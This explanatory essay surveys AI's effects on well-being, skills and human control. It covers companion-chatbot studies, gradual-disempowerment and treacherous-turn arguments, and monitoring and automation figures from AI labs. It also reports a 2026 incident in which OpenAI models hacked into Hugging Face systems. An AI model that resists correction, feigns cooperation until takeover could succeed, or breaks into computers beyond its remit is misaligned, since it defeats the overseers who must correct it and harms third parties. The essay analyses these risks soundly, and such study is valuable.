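Surveys can follow the same people for longer than most trials. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking with characters such as fictional heroes and romantic partners. The first survey had 1,182 participants, and the second had 439 about 12 months later. Both asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, how much they confided in them, and how satisfied, lonely and supported they felt.

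People who used the chatbots intensively at first were more likely to be doing so a year later, and by then they also confided in the chatbots more and used them more for companionship. Still, 108 of the 439 had stopped using them altogether.

The researchers calculated an indirect association between early use and later well-being. They multiplied the link between early and later use by the link between later use and later well-being, after adjusting for how people had felt at the start. The result was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship and confiding. Someone whose early use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would be expected, by this route, to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, or roughly 0.04 points on the study's 7-point scale. All three associations were only just statistically significant, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.048.

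Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. In the abstract, they attribute the link between chatbot use and well-being mainly to reduced in-person contact, but their estimates do not support such a strong claim. The indirect association through in-person contact was about −0.02, while −0.05 to −0.06 remained after accounting for it, so in-person contact explains perhaps a quarter to a third of the link. The remainder was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero.

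These results do not show that the chatbots lowered anyone's well-being. Later use, in-person contact and later well-being were all measured in the second survey, so it is unclear which changed first. Loneliness may lead people to use companions more, as it may have led to heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Adjusting for well-being at the start only partly deals with this, because the first survey could not capture the effects of a break-up or bereavement later in the year.

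In a further check, the researchers replaced later use in their calculations with simulated mixtures of early and later use. The association with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the mixture came closer to early use. That would happen if present unhappiness drives present use, but also if only recent use does harm, so the check doesn't settle the direction of influence. Influence could also run both ways, with loneliness leading to chatbot use and chatbot use leading to less human contact. With a third survey, researchers could see whether a rise in use usually comes before or after a fall in well-being.

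Dropout is another problem, since 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had tended to be less happy and less intensive users from the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not correct for differences they did not measure. Because happier participants were more likely to drop out, the fall in average life satisfaction from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second does not show that individuals became much less satisfied.

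### Evidence that companions reduce loneliness

Other research finds benefits. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that AI companions ease loneliness or help people feel heard, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026). Denton and colleagues cite work in which companions improved longer-term well-being for people who already had moderate social networks.

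Relief from loneliness is a gain on any of the main accounts of welfare, even if it lasts only one evening. But Zhang and colleagues class the De Freitas study among short-term experiments and field studies, and a short study can't establish a lasting benefit or a lasting harm. Surveys of established users leave out people who gave up. In the Character.AI study, all participants had used the app for over a month before joining the study, and half had used it for more than a year, so the sample missed people who disliked it early on and quit.

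Comparisons between users and non-users can also conceal a benefit. Suppose people who use companion chatbots score 5 on a 10-point loneliness scale but would score 6 without them, while everyone else scores 3. The chatbots reduce their users' loneliness, yet a survey would find those users 2 points lonelier than other people.

The favourable and unfavourable findings may both be right. Talking to a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely for an evening and also replace a phone call that would have kept a friendship going. A week-long study would detect only the drop in loneliness, and the month-long randomised trials may also have been too short to detect the harm to the friendship.

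### Skills after a year of AI assistance

Someone who relies on AI may also lose abilities without feeling any worse. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that AI gradually erodes expertise. The study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators in a North American hospital system that had introduced a tool to draft radiation treatment plans, which staff then review and adjust. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff at work in 52 sessions.

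Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. Within months, however, habits began to change. One planner who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the tool's suggestion. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting" because he no longer sensed problems in a plan as quickly. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

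The evidence is mostly people's own accounts of their skills. The only direct test was an informal exercise in which a couple of planners worked without the tool and took longer than they used to. Participants also discussed their worries together in workshops, where one person's remark about losing her instincts could have influenced what others noticed in themselves. Partway through, the researchers added a display of who had made each decision and why, which changed the workplace they were observing. The study had no comparison group of similar staff without the tool. It gives good reason to suspect a loss of skill, but it cannot show how large any loss was.

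Better measurements may exist for other professions. Ehsan and colleagues cite research that found endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at working without AI assistance. According to Denton and colleagues, unguided use of AI can harm learning, but early evidence suggests that carefully designed AI tutoring supports students' development over time.

The study bears on only one side of the feedback loop, the change in people, because the radiation tool was not a chatbot designed to win approval. That side matters because the staff were supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. One doctor said that the new display had helped his team find, in one month, 23 breaches of dose limits that the tool had missed. If staff lose the ability to recognise a bad plan, their approval becomes less reliable, both as a training signal for developers and as a safety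 check for hospitals.

How long the loss would last probably depends on the person. Some staff kept in practice by making one plan a week without the tool, or by betting a coffee on what it would suggest. An experienced planner might recover her speed after a few weeks of this. A newcomer who had always used the tool would have no earlier skill to recover. The researchers also noticed that less experienced staff sometimes trusted the tool even in complex cases. A hospital could measure the loss and the recovery by timing and grading manual plans before introducing such a tool, a year later, and again after a month of regular practice.

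## Loss of control to systems that run without people

The planners in the radiotherapy study were losing practice, but a person still approved every treatment plan. Systems that run without people remove that step and much of the human side of the feedback loop. People lose control when they can no longer correct, redirect or stop the AI systems that affect them. Writers on AI risk say this could happen gradually, as institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them, or abruptly, if a capable system pursued its own goals and resisted correction. The evidence is mostly argument, plus a short record from 2026 of companies running large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

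### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees it. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, obey laws and pass on ideas, so they have had to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more for people than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without it.

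In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms supply goods such as coffee because people have wages to spend on them. If AI systems did most of the work, the money now spent on labour would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. The argument holds only if AI, unlike those machines, can compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, including in any new jobs that appear. Institutions will still need people if a large share of work remains that AI can't do or that customers want a person to do.

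Current wages are a poor test of this premise. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years of automation, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be equally consistent with their account being right or wrong.

This loss of control can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary when it comes.

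### A state that lives on AI-run firms

A hypothetical state shows how the pressure to serve people could weaken. It raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on people's work and spending and 20 from company profits. Spending 10 units on schools and clinics would raise what people produce by 30 units. The state would collect 40% of that, or 12 units, in tax, so even a government that cared only about its budget would spend the money.

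Now suppose AI-run firms do most of the work and supply 90 of the 100 units. The same schools and clinics raise what people produce by only 5, because few employers need them, and the state gets 2 back. The programme now costs the budget a net 8. The government may still pay for it out of conviction or to win votes, but it now has a reason to cut the programme when money is short.

People also have less power when they refuse to cooperate. If half of them stopped working and spending, the state would lose 40 units of revenue under the old arrangement but only 5 under the new one. A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population cannot mistreat that population too badly, and its recruits can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and policing would weaken both limits, along with the threat of revolt.

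Their closest real comparison is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. In such states, people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which has had a large oil income for decades and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes wages. A country's institutions at the time its revenue shifts may therefore matter as much as the shift. Even an oil state needs people as officials and soldiers, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

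### How one loss could lead to another

The state could tax the AI-run firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state, just as the state's reasons to serve them are weakening. People would depend on the government for their rent and no longer fund it. The firms could also spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

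Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, because ideas needed living people to spread them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without benefiting anyone who holds it.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the press covered them, and the text became available to train later models. People could then get a similar personality from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this did little harm. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text, although people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting.

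How bad the outcome would be depends on how far the process goes. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. A hedonist might see no loss in that, but someone who values self-government for its own sake would see a large one. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. That also requires these businesses to be able to spend vast sums without any person or government redirecting the money.

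### Good scores and fewer choices

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier version of the gradual argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but does less for goals they can't. A police force can use it to lower the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, and a company can use it to raise customers' reported satisfaction without improving their lives. People would correct the worst cases at first. But as the systems grew more complicated, fewer people would be able to tell whether a good score reflected a good result, and society would be pursuing many proxies that nobody could properly check.

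Christiano's argument extends Goodhart's law from one model to a whole society. This extension is less certain than the law itself, because societies have several independent ways to find out that a number is misleading. If recorded crime falls but burglaries continue, for example, the victims still know about the burglaries. The argument is stronger for outcomes that no one experiences directly, such as whether a pension fund's strategy is sound.

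*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even AI that does what people intend could leave them with less control, because it can also influence their intentions. The paper defines agency as the ability to predict what one's actions will do and to change the world by acting. For example, an assistant that recommends actions and learns from the user's choices will tend to drop options she rarely takes. This narrows her choices and makes her easier to satisfy. She may still feel fully in charge even after her control has weakened. The paper concludes that unless developers directly penalise loss of agency, reducing it eventually becomes the simplest way for a system to do well.

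They support this with simulations in which a truthful AI system that never coerces anyone recommends actions to a simple learner. Random early biases grew, and the system could change the learner's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This is plausible for the same reason that a small but steady tilt can cause value drift. But simulations of simple learners can show only that agency loss is possible, not that AI systems will converge on it, which is a much stronger claim.

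One could reply that people intend to keep their options open, so an assistant that served their intentions would protect their agency too. Mitelut and colleagues answer that a system able to change people's intentions could change this one as well, so they want developers to treat agency as a separate goal. They also suggest, less convincingly, that a system able to predict a person's future choices often enough, perhaps more than 30% of the time, could be said to pre-empt her agency. Prediction threatens her agency only if someone uses it to remove or steer her choices. A husband may predict his wife's lunch order far more than 30% of the time without taking the choice away from her.

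### Whether people would stop it

People might keep control by owning the AI-run firms. Shareholders today rarely understand a company's daily decisions, yet they can replace its managers or sell their shares. Kulveit and colleagues agree that ownership could keep people wealthy, but doubt that it would keep them in charge once decisions became too fast and complex to follow. Whether they are right probably depends on whether owners can get independent advice. Shareholders can judge managers whose decisions they do not understand because auditors, journalists and rival firms tell them when something looks wrong. If the same few AI systems also did the auditing and reporting, owners would have less control. Ownership would also protect people without shares only indirectly.

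Votes are a stronger protection. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This suggests that a government can serve people whose work it does not need. A defender of the gradual account can answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire themselves. Once the state needed nobody's work, people would have only elections to protect them, and politicians would be relying on AI systems to draft laws and explain them. The gradual account therefore seems most convincing for countries without free elections, where people are already protected mainly by the state's dependence on their work and obedience.

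Well-designed AI could also strengthen human institutions. An assistant loyal to its user could read a 900-page bill for her, find the clause that affects her street and help her object to it. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough, because each could do what its own user asked while society moved away from what people want. For example, a manager's loyal assistant may correctly advise him to dismiss his staff before his competitors dismiss theirs. But the same assistants could warn people where such decisions were leading and help them negotiate a way out, so alignment could still help even if it is not enough.

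The gradual account also has to explain why people would not notice the process and reverse it. Growth could hide it, since an economy can look healthy while people's influence over it shrinks. Competition is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each of two rival states gets 4 from automating alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both automate, and 1 from holding back alone. Each is better off automating whether or not the other does, so both automate and get 2, although both would prefer 3. They need an agreement that each can verify, because understanding the problem doesn't change their incentives.

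States do sometimes reach such agreements, so this reasoning doesn't prove that people would fail, but it does suggest that they would have limited time to act. The citizens of the invented state can threaten to withhold 40 units of revenue before the change but only 5 afterwards, so they have the most power when the problem is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They make a stronger case that people's protection would weaken than that the loss would be permanent. A permanent loss would also require governments or firms to have a lasting way to hold on to power, like the institutions in arguments about lock-in.

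### Systems that resist correction

The argument for an abrupt loss of control starts from how models are trained, and does not need society to change first. Developers train a model on rewards rather than writing its goals directly, so it may learn to pursue something that only happened to earn reward during training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment as a system pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted, even though its developers meant well.

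Some of the same means are useful for very different goals. A system that is trying to win a lawsuit or cure a disease is more likely to succeed if it has money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. If it plans well enough, it will identify human correction as an obstacle, even if survival is not one of its goals for its own sake.

Such a system might also behave well until resistance was likely to work, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. Suppose a system values successfully taking control at 1, being caught at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 0.3. If it chooses by expected value, it will cooperate while its chance of success is below 30%. During that time, it passes the same tests as a system with good goals, so a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

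Christiano's essay combines this with the gradual argument. Systems that seek influence could do well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Society would come to rely on many of them, and a crisis such as a war or a wave of failures could lead them all to stop cooperating at about the same time.

Critics can object that a trained model may have a collection of habits rather than one goal that it pursues for years, so it would have no long-term plan for correction to interfere with. The feedback gaming in training experiments shows that models learn unintended behaviour, but most of it lasted only for a conversation. A system that resisted correction would also face other AI systems monitoring it. Defenders of the argument reply that companies want agents that can pursue a goal for weeks, and that training for this may produce the persistence that current models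 lack. Monitors built from the same model might also share its faults.

The hardest criticism to answer is that proponents of the argument can explain away good behaviour. If a system that cooperates is either safe or waiting for a chance to take control, its cooperation is weak evidence of safety, and only a failure would be informative. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing the argument's steps separately: whether agents ignore limits when that helps with a task, whether they coordinate without instructions, whether they hide what they are doing, and whether people can still stop them.

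### How much AI development runs without people

AI companies are a good place to look for both kinds of loss, because they use AI more heavily than most organisations and use it to build more AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The automation scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

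Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 on any of it. The company based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that AI systems helped evaluate the work of AI systems, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, though the rise is too large to dismiss.

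About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another automated system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reached a person.

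Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read about one transcript in every one or two million by this route. Employees also supervise the tasks they assign, but machines clearly do most of the checking, and the published figures do not include how many harmful actions the monitors missed. If one decision in ten million were harmful and the monitor caught 99% of them, about one a month would still get through.

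People are also becoming the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the main constraint inside the company, an example of Amdahl's law. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a company spends half its development time writing code and the other half reviewing it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the process would be only twice as fast. To go faster, the company has to speed up review as well, either by giving reviewers better tools or by letting AI approve more of the code. The gradual argument predicts this pressure, because review is both the step that slows the company down and the step where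 people exercise control.

### How fast the work is accelerating

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked some of this by examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled from that of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

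METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and seldom made fully independent contributions. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

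Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. People outside a company can therefore underestimate the pace even if they study every model it sells.

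The doubling should be interpreted cautiously because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

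Faster progress matters for control because safeguards take time, though it is not in itself a loss of control. If a company needs a year to develop and test a way of monitoring its models, those models will by then have made about two years' progress at the old rate.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish defended this as a trade-off, and there is a real one, since publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger. With that evidence removed, the public has to trust METR's judgement.

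Even so, METR's access made a difference. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case on the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

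Public tests are becoming less useful for this purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on a benchmark for reproducing published research rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer measure how much more capable one model is than another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

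### The attack on Hugging Face

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in 2026 OpenAI found that some of its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

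In the hack, OpenAI's models got into someone else's computers. This is relevant to one step in the argument for an abrupt loss of control, which is that AI systems may ignore limits. According to the same argument, systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, including access to more computers.

But a break-in alone does not show that a model plans to take control. Training rewards models for scoring well, so a model might break into a computer only because something there would help it with a task. That would be feedback gaming by a far more capable model, though a system that pursues only a high score can still do serious damage. Researchers also have to infer motives from what agents did and wrote, and that record may leave out some of what influenced the agents.

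The order of events matters as much for control as the motive does. OpenAI discovered the hack after it had happened, so its power to stop its models did not prevent it. People who can stop a system won't know to do so until they realise that something is wrong.

### What the pauses showed

OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its models, as it noted in a blog post in early September. The pause shows that a leading company can voluntarily stop part of its work, but it is easier for one company to make that decision about its own systems than for rivals to reach an agreement.

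Slowing the whole industry has proved harder. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and for governments to regulate them. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that companies would set a safe pace themselves. Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change who was in the lead. The companies face the same incentives as the two rival states, and the people involved understand those incentives and describe them openly.

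METR's figure is an average over about a year, most of which came before Amodei wrote his essay. It therefore can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay, although Infobae ran a headline claiming that the company has not put the brakes on AI.

Some companies have since discussed common limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory commit not to train models beyond a certain level until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough. His measure was pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but that the measure has drawbacks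 that a full scheme would have to offset. An obvious drawback is that it leaves out later training, where models learn much of what they need to work as agents. The proposal also relies on companies to keep their own commitments, so it would not remove the incentive to go ahead while others wait.

Nothing in this record amounts to a permanent loss of control. OpenAI could still pause training, and no institution has become unable to function without AI-run research. In the calculation of lasting harm, the incident shows that a serious failure can happen (h is above zero), but it provides little evidence about r, the share that survives, because people could still intervene. They might not be able to intervene if a system had copied itself to computers that nobody could find, or if switching it off did more immediate harm than leaving it on.

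The harm that switching off AI systems could do matters to both the gradual and abrupt arguments. A pause in training at an AI company puts nobody's life at risk. Pausing the systems that ran a country's hospitals, payments and power supply could kill people, so a government might keep them running even after finding good evidence of a fault. The more an institution depends on such systems, the less one can infer from a successful pause at an AI company about whether that institution could stop them. A hospital or a bank could find out by running for a day each year without its AI systems and recording which services failed and whether enough staff still knew how to do the work.

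## Attempts to make feedback track long-term welfare

People can switch off a harmful system only after they notice the harm. Companies, researchers and legislators have also tried to act earlier by changing which outcomes the feedback rewards. Some of these remedies have been tested on millions of people, while others are only mathematical proposals.

### Why returning is a poor measure of benefit

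Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that experiments consistently find people stay with a platform longer when it ranks posts by predicted engagement than when it shows them in chronological order. The researcher Jonathan Stray takes this as partly good news. He argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, because people spend more time on things that matter to them.

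That inference is weaker where use is habitual. Suppose a woman rates her days at 5 out of 10 before she installs an app, and at 6 soon afterwards. A year later she is used to it, and rates her days at 4.5 with the app and 3.5 without it. If she quit, she would have ten days at 3.5 and then return to 5. Using the app always makes the current day better, so she uses it every day and the company records perfect retention. Yet if she quit, she would lose 10 points over the first ten days and gain half a point a day after that, so she would be ahead after a month.

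User retention may be a poor measure of welfare on real platforms. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people gave up Facebook for a time before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being, although Facebook would have counted them as retained users.

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. A teenager can wish that nobody had Snapchat and still be worse off if she is the only one in her class without it.

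### Asking people instead of watching them

An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote *Better Feeds*, which calls on platforms to optimise for long-term user value. The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ties this value to people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and treats what users choose in their settings as the best evidence of these. If few people use the settings, a platform can survey some users and predict the others' answers. Widespread regret, or a feeling of lost self-control, would show that the platform was failing.

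Meta tested the survey approach on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, and described the results in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Each day it asked randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. Judged by these ratings, Meta's earlier rules for identifying users' interests were right in only 48.3% of the cases where they predicted a match, while a model trained on the ratings was right in 63.2%. Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos moderately up or down the feed. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

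So surveying users can improve a feed without reducing engagement. But a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep her up until two in the morning. She answers the survey about one video right after watching it, when she is least likely to regret the evening as a whole. Because engagement rose too, the trial also doesn't show what Meta would do if a change made people more satisfied but less active.

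*Retentive Relevance* describes another survey, which asks people whether they intend to come back for similar content. Their answers predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or other survey questions did, and using them in ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day trial. Next-day return is a short-term measure, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", and it reflects habit as much as value. People who return out of habit can also truthfully say that they intend to come back.

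Delayed ratings reflect the outcome that matters better than immediate ones do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that the dating app Hinge asks users whether they met a match in person and how the date went. Users may quickly approve a charming profile, but they answer the survey after they have had a chance to meet the person. An assistant could similarly ask a user a month later whether she was glad she had followed its advice. However, few platforms use surveys of any kind to steer their feeds directly, because answers are sparse and inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people.

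### Year-long comparison groups

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to exempt some users from every design change for at least 12 months, starting a new group each year. The platform would compare this holdout group with everyone else on retention, satisfaction and measures such as well-being, and publish the results. A short test can lead a platform to reject a good change. If it sent fewer annoying notifications, for example, people might use it less in the first weeks but be more satisfied after several months.

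Long holdouts are feasible. Meta has kept some users free of advertisements for years, and Twitter kept some without personalised feeds for years. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. Small platforms would also have to hold out a much larger share of their users. If half of all users normally stay for the year, a platform with 100 million users needs a holdout group of about 20,000, or 0.02%, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in retention of one percentage point. A platform with 100,000 users would need to hold out more than a quarter of them, because its comparison group is also small.

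A company could also make its new design look good by neglecting the old one. If it stopped retraining the models that serve the holdout group, those users would get steadily worse recommendations. Moehring and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to inspect both versions.

Even a well-run holdout compares this year's design only with last year's. If both versions reduce people's sleep by an hour, the comparison won't show the loss. Twitter's holdout was more informative because it withheld personalisation altogether. For a chat assistant, the closest equivalent would be a group that agreed to go without it for some months, though these volunteers would probably be less attached to it than most users.

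### Training for long-term satisfaction

After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in 2025, it said it was revising how it collected feedback and used it in training, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain how it would measure this, and it gave no results.

Denton and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, which they call long-horizon alignment. Developers would train on signals from whole conversations and from months of use, and would balance immediate usefulness against later effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. Evidence of these later effects now comes mostly from diaries and repeated surveys, arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely influences the next one. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet trained a model this way.

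The central difficulty with longer-term feedback, as in the formal models, is that it penalises delayed harm but also rewards influence that takes time to have an effect. Suppose a company trains a tutoring assistant on how satisfied students are after six months. An assistant that did students' homework would score badly once they failed their exams, so the longer horizon discourages this. But the assistant could also raise its score by convincing students that they can't study without it, or that exams hardly matter. Such persuasion might take weeks, so training on single answers would give little reward for it.

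Using an outcome that the assistant can't easily influence can reduce this problem. For instance, a teacher who has never used an AI tutor can mark the exams of students who have. This works for skills and facts, but no equivalent examiner can judge whether someone's marriage is going well.

A company could also use long-term surveys to reject bad versions rather than to pick the best one. Suppose it has 20 candidates whose six-month scores follow a bell curve. The top scorer would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Rejecting the two worst and choosing among the rest on other grounds would raise the expected score by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The second method selects far less strongly for anything that raises the score, whether slow manipulation or real improvement, so the company would have to decide how far it trusts the survey.

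### Limits on how far a system may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose letting a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within constraints on how it changes her. They treat her preferences as layers, from passing wants through practical goals to her identity and values, and track her beliefs separately. The table lists the five constraints and a weakness of each.

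| Constraint | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals and values do not conflict too much | A system could end the conflict by weakening her values |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she approves of how things went | The system may have influenced her approval |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay near where a comparison system would have left them | It limits good changes as well as bad ones |
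| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow, on average | Somebody has to decide what counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | She may need to commit to something |

The constraints work better together than separately. Bob's conversion to a conspiracy theorist in the earlier example would satisfy the second constraint, because he would endorse it afterwards, but it would fail the fourth if the content had given him false beliefs.

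Bounded influence is the most direct attempt to control preference shift. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the actual system and under the comparison system. The constraint has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B limits the total shift, added up over the whole period, and δ limits the shift at any one time. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 50 weeks uses 5 units of B, while one that disappears after 5 weeks uses only 0.5. The rule therefore penalises lasting influence more heavily. This is useful if the influence is harmful, but the rule would also penalise beneficial influence, such as a language course that gives students a lasting love of Italian poetry.

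Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the comparison path, however long she took to get there. A sudden jump to just under δ would pass, while a gradual drift to just over it would fail. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an even chance of making someone much more or much less religious could appear to have no influence, because the two shifts cancel out. Measuring the change from one step to the next would fix the first problem, and comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix the second.

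Any such rule also needs a comparison system. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. Their paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiment, and they leave the size of every limit open. In a modest first test, researchers could survey people's views on a topic, assign them to assistants with and without a limit on influence, and check whether the limit held.

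### Less agreeable assistants, and whether people want them

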